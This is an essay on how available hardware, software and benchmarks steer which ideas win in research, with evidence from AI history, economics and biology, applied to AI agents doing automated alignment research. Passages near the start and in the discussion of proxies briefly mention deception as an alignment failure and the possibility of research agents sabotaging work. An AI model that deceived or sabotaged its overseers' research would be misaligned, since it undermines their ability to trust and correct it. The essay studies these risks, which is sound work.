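# The hardware and software lottery, and how existing tools may steer automated alignment research

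## The hardware lottery: what the thesis says and where it came from

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. People have done nearly all of this research so far, using tools they built for themselves, such as software libraries, collections of test questions, datasets, and small models that take little compute to experiment on. AI systems have now begun to do some of the research with the same tools. Will they end up investigating whatever suits those tools?

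Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called parameters, until the output improves. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network, mostly by examining its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare their results. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small dataset, to change a particular behaviour. An AI research agent is a language model that works on a computer in a loop, writing code, running an experiment, reading the result and picking the next experiment. Researchers call an agent that does this for alignment, with little human help, an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. Its toolkit is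 everything people give it to work with, including libraries, benchmarks, datasets, models and computing power.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested automated alignment researchers (AARs) on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. For each one, the agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model, and tried to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks at once without losing much general ability. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a one-shot method for the same benchmarks, and the best agent methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the human ideas to start from did not help.

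People still did much to set the agenda. The agents worked on failures that public benchmarks could already measure, and people had to build those benchmarks. Much alignment research has no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) stresses the field's "fuzzy" tasks, many of which are hard for anyone to supervise. If agents move towards the measurable work because the tools for it exist, alignment research will repeat a pattern familiar from the history of computer science.

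### Hooker's argument

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) named the pattern in an essay called *The Hardware Lottery*. A hardware lottery, as she defines it, is a case where an idea wins because it suits the software and hardware to hand, and would not have won on its merits against the other directions that researchers might have taken. Her definition already covers software, but it helps to keep three effects apart:

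- In a hardware lottery in the narrow sense, an idea wins because the chips of the day run it fast.
- In a software lottery, an idea wins because existing languages, libraries and frameworks make it easy to write.
- In a benchmark lottery, a term from Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, a method looks best because of which tests the field happens to use.

Hooker's reasoning starts from the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A happy marriage needs many things to go right, and one missing thing can ruin it. Hooker argues that the same is true of most breakthroughs in computer science. The idea has to be sound, and someone must have a machine that can run it at a reasonable cost and a programming language that doesn't make it too hard to write. Without the machine, the experiment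 fails, and to outsiders the failure looks much like that of a bad idea.

Suppose that half of all new ideas are sound, and that an idea succeeds when it is sound and the right tools exist, and fails otherwise. Suppose also that the tools are equally likely to exist for sound and unsound ideas. If they exist for 95 per cent of ideas, a failure lowers the chance that the idea was sound from 50 per cent to about 5. If they exist for only 20 per cent, a failure lowers it to about 44. A researcher who forgets about the tools will put the chance at about 5 per cent in both cases.

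Hooker argues that researchers forgot hardware's influence because for decades they had little reason to think about it. Chip makers expected the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which made general-purpose processors a safe product and specialised designs a risky one. Machine-learning researchers had no way to influence this, so they came to treat hardware as a fixed constraint to work around and judged algorithms as though it had no effect on the results.

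### Babbage, neural networks and LISP

Hooker's earliest example is the Analytical Engine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Revolutionary Babbage Engine*, Babbage turned to the design in 1834. It had separate memory and processing units, took its input from punched cards, and was arguably the first programmable computer. Babbage never built it, which Hooker attributes partly to his difficulty in making parts with enough precision. Engineers rediscovered the main concepts about a century later, when they could build with vacuum tubes developed for radio and radar.

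The precision explanation is weaker than Hooker allows. Between 1985 and 2002 the Science Museum in London built another of Babbage's machines, Difference Engine No. 2, from his own drawings. The builders used modern manufacturing methods but took care not to exceed the precision Babbage could have reached, and the machine works. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that precision did not limit him, and that politics, economics and personalities had as much to do with his failures as technology did. Alan Weissberger's *Charles Babbage, 'Irascible Genius,' and the First Computer* reports a 2008 lecture by Doron Swade, the curator who led the project. Swade said that Babbage quarrelled with his chief engineer over pay, costs got out of control, and the government cut off funding in 1842. Babbage never made a serious attempt to build the Analytical Engine.

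The success of Difference Engine No. 2 removes the best reason for thinking that Victorian workshops could not have built a general-purpose computer, though it does not prove that they could have, because the machine was a calculator and much simpler than the Analytical Engine. Babbage's case still fits the *Anna Karenina* principle, since something necessary was missing, but it may well have been money or tact.

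Neural networks are a much better example. Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each parameter should change to reduce the network's error, to 1963. Other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988, and in 1989 researchers combined it with convolutional networks, a design suited to images. Most of the algorithmic parts were then in place, but deep neural networks (those with many layers) took roughly another two decades to gain wide acceptance. Hooker attributes most of that delay to hardware.

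The main operation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which the machine multiplies a large grid of parameters by a grid of inputs and adds up the products. Most of these multiplications do not depend on each other, so a machine could do many of them at the same time. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, handles a wide variety of tasks but only a few at once, so deep networks took far too long to train on CPUs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many small, identical calculations in parallel, because drawing video game graphics requires it. In the 2000s researchers began to use GPUs for neural networks, and training deep ones became practical.

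According to Hooker, a series of essays in the early 1980s had already argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism, about twenty years before researchers had suitable hardware. Researchers tried to build special neural-network hardware in the late 1980s and 1990s, but their efforts stayed fragmented, with no shared software and no consumer market to fund them. The hardware that eventually worked was graphics processors developed for video games, so "lottery" is a fair word for how neural-network researchers got it.

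To show the size of the jump, Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats with a paper from a year later that, by her account, did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The two papers support her point, though her hardware figure for the second needs correcting. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes the Google project, which trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores for three days. The network's best single unit told faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always guessing "no face". Other units responded to cats and human bodies.

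Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment with a similar network of 1.8 billion parameters. They used three servers, each with two quad-core processors and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Hooker's figures seem to describe a single server, with processors counted as cores. The corrected comparison is still 1,000 machines against three, and the best face unit in the three-server experiment reached 88.2 per cent.

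The 2013 paper also describes researchers changing a network to suit the hardware. Each unit in this kind of network takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most entries in the network's grid of parameters are zero. GPUs handle dense grids well and sparse ones poorly, and the team's first program ran at about 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. The team then grouped the units into blocks and gave every unit in a block the same patch. This turned the sparse calculation into many small dense ones and raised speeds to between roughly 700 and 900 billion operations a second. The change was small and sensible, but if thousands of research teams make similar adjustments every year, the ideas of a whole field will drift towards what the chip does well.

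Hooker's software example is LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that dominated AI until the mid-1990s. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge as facts and logical rules and a program reasons over them. Both languages handle logical expressions well, but neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people who wanted to study them used lower-level languages such as C++. By her account, a healthy supply of software made for neural networks, such as Torch, began to grow only in the 2000s. Hooker concludes that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the existing tools so easily.

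That is probably right, but the influence must have run the other way too. Researchers who already believed in logic had good reason to choose, teach and improve languages made for it. The languages helped keep symbolic AI popular, but Hooker's evidence does not settle whether they made it popular in the first place.

### What would have happened otherwise

The claim that an idea won because of its tools implies that it would have lost, or won later, with different ones. We can't rerun the history of AI to check, and Hooker concedes that there are few data points and that it is hard to model how an idea would have fared on other hardware. This difficulty also makes it easy for anyone whose idea has failed to blame the hardware.

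Still, people can sometimes check whether a particular claim about a hardware lottery is true. Le and colleagues suspected that earlier work had found so few high-level features like their face detector partly because training took so long that researchers had shrunk their datasets and networks to finish in a reasonable time. They tested this by using more computing power. Babbage's case offers a clearer test, since the Science Museum in effect checked whether poor tools explained his failure, and the result went against that explanation.

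It is hard to check whether an idea that never got suitable hardware would have succeeded with it. We know that bad hardware held back neural networks because they eventually got good hardware and succeeded. Hooker's strongest evidence is therefore of a delayed success. Ideas that bad hardware held back for good leave no such evidence, and there may be many of them or hardly any. The effect of tools is easier to check with AI agents, because an experimenter can give the same agent two different toolkits and compare what it does with each.

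### Whether fit is part of merit

Even if neural networks won because they suited GPUs, that isn't obviously a problem. For most purposes, an algorithm is better if it makes good use of the machines people can buy.

The best-known text behind this view is older than Hooker's essay. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but progress then stalled and a more general method that could use more computation overtook it. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton attributes it to the exponentially falling price of computation. Over any period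 much longer than a research project, he argues, the methods that can use more computation will win, and he names search and learning as two that seem to scale without limit. On this view, a method is good because it can take advantage of increasingly cheap computation.

On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind present two opposing views of Hooker's thesis. The first is that if scaling is what counts, deep learning "won fair and square", and sharing one kind of hardware may even let ideas compete more fairly. The second is that such complete dominance may be the biggest lottery effect of all, because nobody notices the missing alternatives until they need one.

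The weak point in Sutton's argument is that it treats computation as a single quantity, when chips do not speed up all kinds equally. A modern accelerator runs dense matrix multiplication very fast but helps much less with irregular computation, as Coates and colleagues found with their sparse network. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on CPUs and badly on specialised accelerators. The process also reinforces itself, because chip designers optimise for the methods people use, and people use the methods that run well on the chips. After ten years of this, the fact that the dominant method scales best on the dominant hardware is no longer much evidence about the method itself.

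*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), a blog post, argues explicitly against Hooker. It treats brains and neural networks as two versions of the same basic principles, adapted to different machines. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so it does best with sparse, slow connections, and it must learn from one experience at a time. A GPU has ample power but works best with dense matrices, and moving data in and out of memory slows it down. By the post's estimate, a leading chip of the time matched the brain in raw operations, but it had 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the brain's 1 to 10 trillion synapses. The post concludes that successful methods are "not arbitrary" because they apply the shared principles to a given machine, and the machines have the form they do for physical reasons. The writer admits to overstating the case for rhetorical effect and grants that a "parallel"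 tree of technology, suited to brain-like hardware, remains much less explored. The post and Hooker therefore disagree less than it seems. Both hold that the winning method depends on the machine, but they differ over how much researchers lose by exploring one branch, and neither has a way to measure that loss.

Even chess, Sutton's first example, no longer fits his argument as neatly. Leela, a program that learned the game from its rules alone by playing at enormous scale, was the kind of winner Sutton would predict. But *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) recounts that the team behind the older program Stockfish then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, put it inside their efficient search program, and beat Leela. This counts against a crude reading of Sutton in which the bigger model always wins. It doesn't support Hooker's argument, because Stockfish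 won by making better use of the hardware, and Sutton's defenders want to count fit with hardware as merit.

Hooker has continued to question how much can be gained from making models bigger. In 2020 she compared trying to reach human-like intelligence by enlarging neural networks to building a ladder to the moon. Language models have improved enormously since then, in large part because developers used far more computation, so the comparison now looks less convincing. She again asked whether bigger is always better in an essay on AI regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on a later essay of hers, lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters against Falcon with 180 billion. Parameter counts leave out how much data and computation went into training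 each model, so these examples show that size alone is a poor guide to performance, but not that more computation has stopped helping.

Treating a method's fit with available hardware as part of its merit is mostly sound for someone who wants the best chess program or the most accurate image classifier. The score measures roughly what they want, so the method that scores best on their machines is the right one to use. In such cases, Hooker's complaint is about the long run, and about other research directions that might have led further.

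Alignment research differs because its scores are only proxies for its goal, which is a model that behaves well in situations no benchmark covers, including some that nobody has thought of. A method can suit the existing libraries and benchmarks and still be useless for that goal, and its score won't show this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how, even if the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, the research could look convincing while humans and agents miss the same systematic errors, leaving developers confident in a system they have failed to align.

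## How tools steer research: the mechanism, and evidence from other sciences

Tools mostly change how much work it takes to try an idea, and seldom rule one out. A researcher with limited time can therefore make many attempts at some ideas and very few at others. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how much difference this can make.

### Counting trials

Suppose a researcher, human or AI, has a budget of H hours to spend on an idea. The set-up cost, s, is what the researcher must spend before the first trial, for example on writing code or collecting data. The run cost, c, is what each trial takes after that. The number of trials is then

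n = (H − s) / c

If every trial has the same chance p of success, and the trials are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose two ideas each get a budget of 200 hours. The weaker idea has a good library, and the better one has no existing tools.

| | Weaker idea, good tools | Better idea, no tools |
|---|---|---|
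| Chance of success per trial (p) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Set-up cost (s) | 10 hours | 140 hours |
| Run cost (c) | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Trials in 200 hours (n) | 95 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one success | about 62% | about 17% |

The weaker idea is more than three times as likely to produce a result in 200 hours, even though the better idea is three times as likely to work on any given trial. With 95 trials, the better idea would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. Doubling the budget to 400 hours raises the chances to about 86 per cent for the weaker idea and 55 per cent for the better one, so the weaker idea is still more likely to succeed.

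The better idea fails all six of its trials about 83 per cent of the time, so here too, failure without tools is weak evidence against an idea.

Real trials are not independent, because researchers learn from their failures. The model is therefore probably too favourable to the better idea, since six trials give researchers little to learn from. The model also assumes that researchers recognise a success, which is often untrue in alignment research.

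A researcher with 200 hours is right to pick the weaker idea. But the 140 hours of set-up for the other idea might produce a tool that fifty other people could use, and the researcher has little reason to count the benefit to them.

### Feedback and lock-in

A method that works also becomes easier to use, because some of the people it attracts fix bugs, write tutorials and make the tool faster. Suppose they cut the time per run for the weaker idea from two hours to one. The next researcher can then run 190 trials in 200 hours, and the chance of success rises from 62 to about 85 per cent. Nobody has improved the tools for the other idea, so its chance is still 17 per cent.

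Economists call this kind of feedback increasing returns, meaning that the more people use something, the better it gets for the next user. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market of this kind would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but economists had no way to work out which firm that would be. In the 1980s Brian Arthur treated the growth of the market as a process subject to random events, which can tip it towards one firm or another.

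A simplified example, not Arthur's own, shows how this can happen. Researchers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between methods X and Y. Because of their training, half prefer X and half prefer Y. Each researcher's preferred method is worth an extra three and a half points to them. Each person who picks a method also makes it worth one point more to later arrivals, who have more code to copy and more people to ask. At first everyone follows their own preference. But once either method is four users ahead, its lead outweighs anyone's preference, and everyone after that picks it. On average, one method gets four users ahead after 16 arrivals. X and Y are equally likely to win, and the order of the early arrivals decides which one does.

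The method that wins can also be the worse one. Suppose all researchers have the same preferences, method X is worth 10 points at the start and gains one point with each user, and method Y starts at 8 and gains three. The first researcher picks X, which makes X more attractive to the second, and every later researcher picks X too. After ten users, X is worth 20 points and Y is still worth 8. If the same ten people had chosen Y, it would be worth 38.

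In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that small historical events can lock an economy into a path like this. The path need not be efficient, ordinary knowledge of supply and demand does not predict it, and standard taxes or subsidies do not easily change it. He added that the problem can get worse when people form rational expectations about what others will choose, as a doctoral student does when picking the library that everyone will probably be using in three years. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), stressed that the overall result can be inefficient even when every individual, like the researcher with 200 hours, chooses perfectly rationally.

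A tool can become more valuable as more people use it, even if nobody improves it. *Path dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of track gauges, which are worth more to a railway if more of its connecting railways use them. The same happens in research, where a result is easier to publish, compare and build on if it comes from tools that others in the field use. Neural networks and GPUs went through this kind of feedback loop once GPUs had made deep networks practical.

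### The QWERTY dispute

The fact that something won early and stayed does not show that something better lost. The best-known warning against that inference is the typewriter keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY layout as an example of a standard that history had locked in. The usual story is that August Dvorak designed a better layout in the 1930s, but it never had a chance because typists had already learned QWERTY and offices had already bought QWERTY machines.

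The evidence that Dvorak's layout was better came largely from a US Navy study. MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports that the Navy retrained 14 typists on it in 1944. They matched their old QWERTY speeds after an average of 52 hours of training, and by the end they typed 74 per cent faster than before and much more accurately. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that a 1956 test by the US General Services Administration found QWERTY at least as efficient, and that research from the 1950s to the 1970s found little or no advantage for Dvorak.

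Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior, contrary to David and Arthur's claims. They also pointed out significant flaws in the Navy study. Typists stayed with QWERTY, but they would also have stayed if switching had not been worth the trouble.

The dispute doesn't affect Arthur's mathematics, since he showed only that an inefficient lock-in is possible. Showing that one has happened is difficult because people rarely build the losing option properly and measure it. Hooker faced the same difficulty with ideas that never got suitable hardware.

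Testing whether tools change what researchers work on is easier than testing whether the result is worse. Biology is well suited to the easier test because it has thousands of comparable things to study, and tools exist for only some of them.

### Which proteins and genes biologists study

Human cells make 518 protein kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off. In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) counted the citations to each kinase before and after 2002, when biologists published a map of the whole family. Before the map, 84 per cent of about 80,000 citations went to 50 kinases, roughly a tenth of the family. Although the map gave researchers hundreds of alternatives, the same 50 received 77 per cent of the citations from 2003 to 2008 and 74 per cent in 2009. The 300 kinases that were least cited in 2002 received 5 per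 cent of the citations in 2009.

Habit could explain that just as well as tools could. The team found a better test in the 48 nuclear hormone receptors, proteins that respond to molecules such as steroids and control which genes are active. Biologists discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s, without knowing what they did or which natural molecules they responded to. Drug companies considered them all promising and tried to make a chemical probe for each, a small molecule that activates or blocks one receptor so that researchers can see what changes. They succeeded with only some of the receptors.

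By 2009, high-quality probes were commercially available for all 19 of the most-cited receptors, but for only 2 of the other 29. Eight of the newly discovered receptors had become major research topics, and a good commercial probe was the only thing the team knew all eight had in common. Chemists had also described probes for many of the neglected receptors, but these worked poorly in cells, could not reach their target in a living body or were not for sale. Genetic links to disease had attracted researchers to certain receptors early on, but the availability of probes seemed to matter more in the long run.

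Isserlin and colleagues accept that they cannot separate causation from correlation. The timing supports their view, since research on a receptor tended to pick up when a probe for it came out. But the receptors that yielded good probes may also have been easier to study in other ways, and suppliers are more likely to sell probes that people already want. The six most-cited receptors in 1999 were still the top six in 2009, and their share of citations went from 71 to 72 per cent, perhaps because each had a marketed drug. The receptors provide the strongest correlational evidence because so many began from a similar position, but nobody assigned the probes at random.

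In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) trained a statistical model to predict how many publications each human protein-coding gene had. The model used 430 features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its product different tissues make. On genes held back from training, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 15 of the features, the correlation was 0.61. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affected how easily a gene can be studied with traditional methods.

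When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on the corresponding genes in animals and other laboratory organisms, the correlation of their predictions rose further, to 0.87. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also seemed to go to genes that were easier to study. The model's features predicted NIH funding with a correlation of 0.70, and adding 3,176 features about known links between genes and diseases raised this only to 0.73. The disease features alone gave 0.43.

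Biologists pay more attention to important genes, but not in proportion to their importance. The most-studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance in large genetic studies, but they received about 13 times as much attention. Genes reported earlier also received more attention. The 16 per cent of genes that researchers had reported by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015.

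This evidence doesn't establish cause. A protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to detect, but it may also do more for the body. Publications on the mouse version of a gene could make the human version easier to study, or scientists could be studying both because the gene matters. The predictions show that convenience and history track attention very closely, but not how much of that relationship is due to tools.

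### AI tools and the breadth of science

The largest study of this kind is about natural scientists' use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to today's chatbots, and checked its results against human experts' judgements. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

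Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of that gap probably exists because the researchers who take up AI differ from those who don't, although the gap persisted among scientists with similar early careers.

The team then measured how wide a range of subjects the papers covered. A second language model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each field, the team drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't, found the centre of each group, and took the distance from the centre to the farthest paper as the group's "knowledge extent". They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than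 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers clustered in subjects with more available data, while a subject's original impact and its priority for funders had almost no relation to where the papers appeared. They argue that AI methods need data, so scientists who use them gather where data is plentiful and move away from questions with little data. They compare this to searching under a lamp post, and worry that science is automating established fields faster than it opens new ones.

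The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that adopting AI "shrinks" the range of topics, but the paper later acknowledges that it cannot fully identify the causal link. It compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than following a field before and after AI arrived while holding other things fixed. Shared vocabulary may also explain at least part of the gap. Papers that share a method use many of the same words, so a model that places papers by their text may put them closer together. A sample of papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow for the same reason.

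One of the paper's results points the other way. Papers that cite an AI paper spread 3.46 per cent farther from it than papers citing a non-AI paper spread from theirs, so individual AI papers seem to lead to a slightly wider range of work. The papers citing an AI paper also cite one another 22 per cent less often. Hao and colleagues picture many researchers building on the same few popular results and paying little attention to one another's work. That would make duplicated work more likely, and they found that the closest pairs of papers with no citation between them were much closer together than the closest pairs with one.

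### Testing the streetlight effect

In an old joke, a man searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Economists have tested whether scientists also search where it is easiest to look, using designs that give stronger evidence about cause. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) begins with a mathematical model of how good data could make research worse.

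Five people each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. Nobody knows a project's value until someone tries it, and everyone sees the results after the first round. People who pick the same project all receive its full value, just as scientists can all build on the same published finding.

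With no data at the start, it makes sense for everybody to try a different project. This reveals all five values, so everyone picks the best project in the second round. Each person expects 3.6 in the first round and about 11 in the second, or 14.6 in total, and the group has a 67 per cent chance of finding a project worth 15.

Now suppose that everyone knows from the start that one of the projects is worth 6. Anyone who takes it twice gets 12 for certain. Someone who explores alone in the first round expects 3.6 from that round. In the second round they have a 20 per cent chance of having found the project worth 15, and otherwise they go back to the 6, so their expected total is 11.4. Nobody explores, so nobody finds the project worth 15, and everyone gets 12, which is less than they would have expected with no information. This happens even though the data was accurate and nobody made a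 mistake, because the whole group can use what an explorer learns but only the explorer accepts a lower expected return to learn it.

Data has this effect only when it reveals a middling project. If it reveals a worthless one, people avoid that project and explore the rest, and if it reveals the best one, everybody gains.

Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 people play the game, searching mountains for gems over 720 rounds. In some rounds the experimenters revealed the contents of one mountain. Revealing a medium-value gem lowered the group's earnings by about 5 per cent compared with revealing nothing, cut the share of unknown mountains that players explored by 38.6 percentage points, and made them 56 per cent less likely to find the best gem when there was one. Revealing a low-value gem had no clear effect. These effects are causal because the experimenters decided what each group saw. The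 players were mostly students and the gems were imaginary, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect is in real research.

For that, the team studied the search for the genes behind diseases. They used DisGeNET, a database that scores the strength of the evidence linking a gene to a disease, to sort genes into low, medium and high value for each of several thousand diseases. They then looked at what scientists had found by 2000 and what happened over the next two decades. In a simple comparison, diseases whose best early finding was a medium-value gene were 11 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only low-value findings. When a breakthrough did come, it took 1.7 years longer. The paper's headline figures are larger, at 16 percentage points and 2.8 years.

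Their example is Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with almost no HDL cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which then drew much of the attention. The cause was a different gene, ABCA1, which nobody identified until 1999. In Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, early work found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991. The two diseases had similar numbers of publications.

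Diseases differ in many ways, so a comparison like this can mislead. To get closer to a causal estimate, the team used the genes that humans share with laboratory mice. A human gene is cheaper to study if mice have a version of it, because researchers can experiment on the mouse. Such genes entered the scientific literature 2.6 years earlier on average, and were about 27 per cent more likely to appear there before 2000. The team reasoned that luck determines what fraction of the genes a disease shares with mice are medium-value. The fraction was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Diseases with a larger fraction were more likely to have an early medium-value finding. Using only this variation, the team again found that such findings were followed by fewer breakthroughs, fewer new genes explored and longer delays.

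The estimate is causal only if the share of medium-value genes affects later breakthroughs solely through the early finding, which may not be true. If many of the genes that a disease shares with mice are of medium value, there may be fewer high-value ones among them to find. The DisGeNET score also depends on the number of supporting sources, so it partly measures how much attention a gene has had. The team's best response is a check on diseases for which scientists had found a high-value gene by 2019. Even among these diseases, where there was a high-value gene to find, those with a medium-value early finding took longer. Scientists also explored fewer new genes in the years right after a medium-value discovery, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

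Competition weakened the effect. In the experiment, it shrank when only three players could profit from the same mountain and vanished when only one could. In the disease data, it was strongest where few scientists were at work (17 percentage points fewer breakthroughs) and disappeared where there were many. This could matter for AI agents that share a toolkit and a common pool of results. Agents that share credit for the group's success don't compete, so whoever runs them would have to assign them different directions.

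### When better tools widen research

Laboratory mice also provide the best evidence that tools can have the opposite effect. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice. Cre-lox lets researchers alter a gene in chosen tissues, and the Onco technique produces mice prone to cancer. DuPont placed strict conditions on academic use. In the late 1990s it signed agreements with the NIH that gave academic scientists a free licence, dropped DuPont's claims on their later discoveries, and made the mice available to researchers through a large non-profit repository.

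Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, treated the agreements as a natural experiment. They traced more than 2,000 engineered mice through the articles that first described them. About a tenth of the articles concerned Cre-lox or Onco mice, and the rest described mice the agreements didn't cover. The team compared how citations to the two groups of articles changed over the same period, which removes trends common to both, such as the general growth of mouse research. Mouse researchers hadn't expected the agreements, so they had little chance to change their plans in advance.

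Citations to the affected mice rose significantly, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited them before. The follow-on work appeared in a wider range of journals and used many keywords that were new for a given mouse. The type of research that grew depended on what the old rules had blocked. DuPont had restricted the distribution of Cre-lox mice most heavily, and citations to them grew in basic research journals. Scientists could already get Onco mice but needed separate licences as they moved towards applications, and citations to those grew in applied journals.

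A chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows the pattern for articles from 1992 to 1994. Articles normally attract fewer new keywords as they age, because later citations cover similar ground, but the Cre-lox and Onco articles attracted more once access improved. The published version of the study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), also reported that cheaper access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which had been a worry about weakening a patent.

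This is good causal evidence, provided the two groups of mice would otherwise have followed similar paths. In the trial-count model, the agreements lowered the set-up cost. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that data narrowed research by making one answer look good enough. The NIH agreements gave a general instrument, which made no particular answer look better, to people who already had their own questions and used it for different things.

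Hoelzemann and colleagues similarly think funders should pay for "floodlights" that cover a whole field. They praise the Human Genome Project, which mapped all human genes, and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, including those of many proteins that researchers have hardly studied. But the kinase citations show how slowly research can spread out after a complete map is available. Isserlin and colleagues point out that genome-wide experiments regularly turn up promising proteins that biologists know little about. To follow one up, a laboratory needs a purified protein, a good antibody or a chemical probe, and has to make its own if nobody sells one. Most laboratories choose proteins that already have these reagents, so Isserlin and colleagues propose making high-quality reagents for every human protein.

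Genome-wide data might not be enough to get neglected genes studied. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) found that genome-wide experiments often detect these genes, but researchers tend to leave them out when they summarise and write up the results, and later studies don't pick them up again. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found the same pattern early in the pandemic. Genome-wide data had identified human genes that were probably important in COVID-19, but scientists were ignoring those they had not studied before the disease appeared.

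A shortage of tools can't be the whole explanation, because scientists don't need an antibody to mention a gene in an abstract. Isserlin and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Scientists grow attached to the proteins they know and build their expertise around them, and grant panels ask for preliminary data, which is much easier to supply for a protein that many scientists already study.

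## Interpretability libraries and ready-made model components

Interpretability has ready-made tools comparable to the antibodies and chemical probes used in biology. To study what happens inside a network, researchers need access to its activations, and often a second network that breaks those activations into pieces a person can understand. They can build what they need themselves or download it for models that others have already covered.

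### How a library reads and changes a model

The ordinary code for running a language model predicts the next word and throws away most of the activations it computed. An interpretability library adds hooks, which are functions that run at chosen points in the forward pass, the single run from input to output. A hook can save the activation at its point or replace it before the run continues.

Activation patching does both. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model keeps the information that a sentence is about France. The model reads "The capital of France is" and gives every possible next word a score. "Paris" scores 6 points more than "Rome", and hooks save all the activations. Then the model reads "The capital of Italy is", and "Paris" scores 4 points less than "Rome". The researcher runs the Italian sentence again, but this time a hook replaces one activation, say the one after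 layer 3 at the word "Italy", with the one saved at "France". Suppose "Paris" now comes out 4 points ahead. The swap has moved the difference from −4 to 4, when a complete switch would have moved it to 6, so it has restored

(4 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.8

or 80 per cent of the effect. (The numbers are made up.) Repeating the swap at every layer and every word traces the route that the information takes. In a case like this, swaps at the country's name tend to matter in the early layers and swaps at the last word in the late ones, because by then the model has moved the information to where it makes its prediction. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, needs 60 runs for a five-word sentence, which a laptop can do in seconds.

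Hooks make the experiment easy to write as well as to run. The introductory example for TransformerLens, probably the best-known library of this kind, loads GPT-2 Small and saves its activations in two lines of code.

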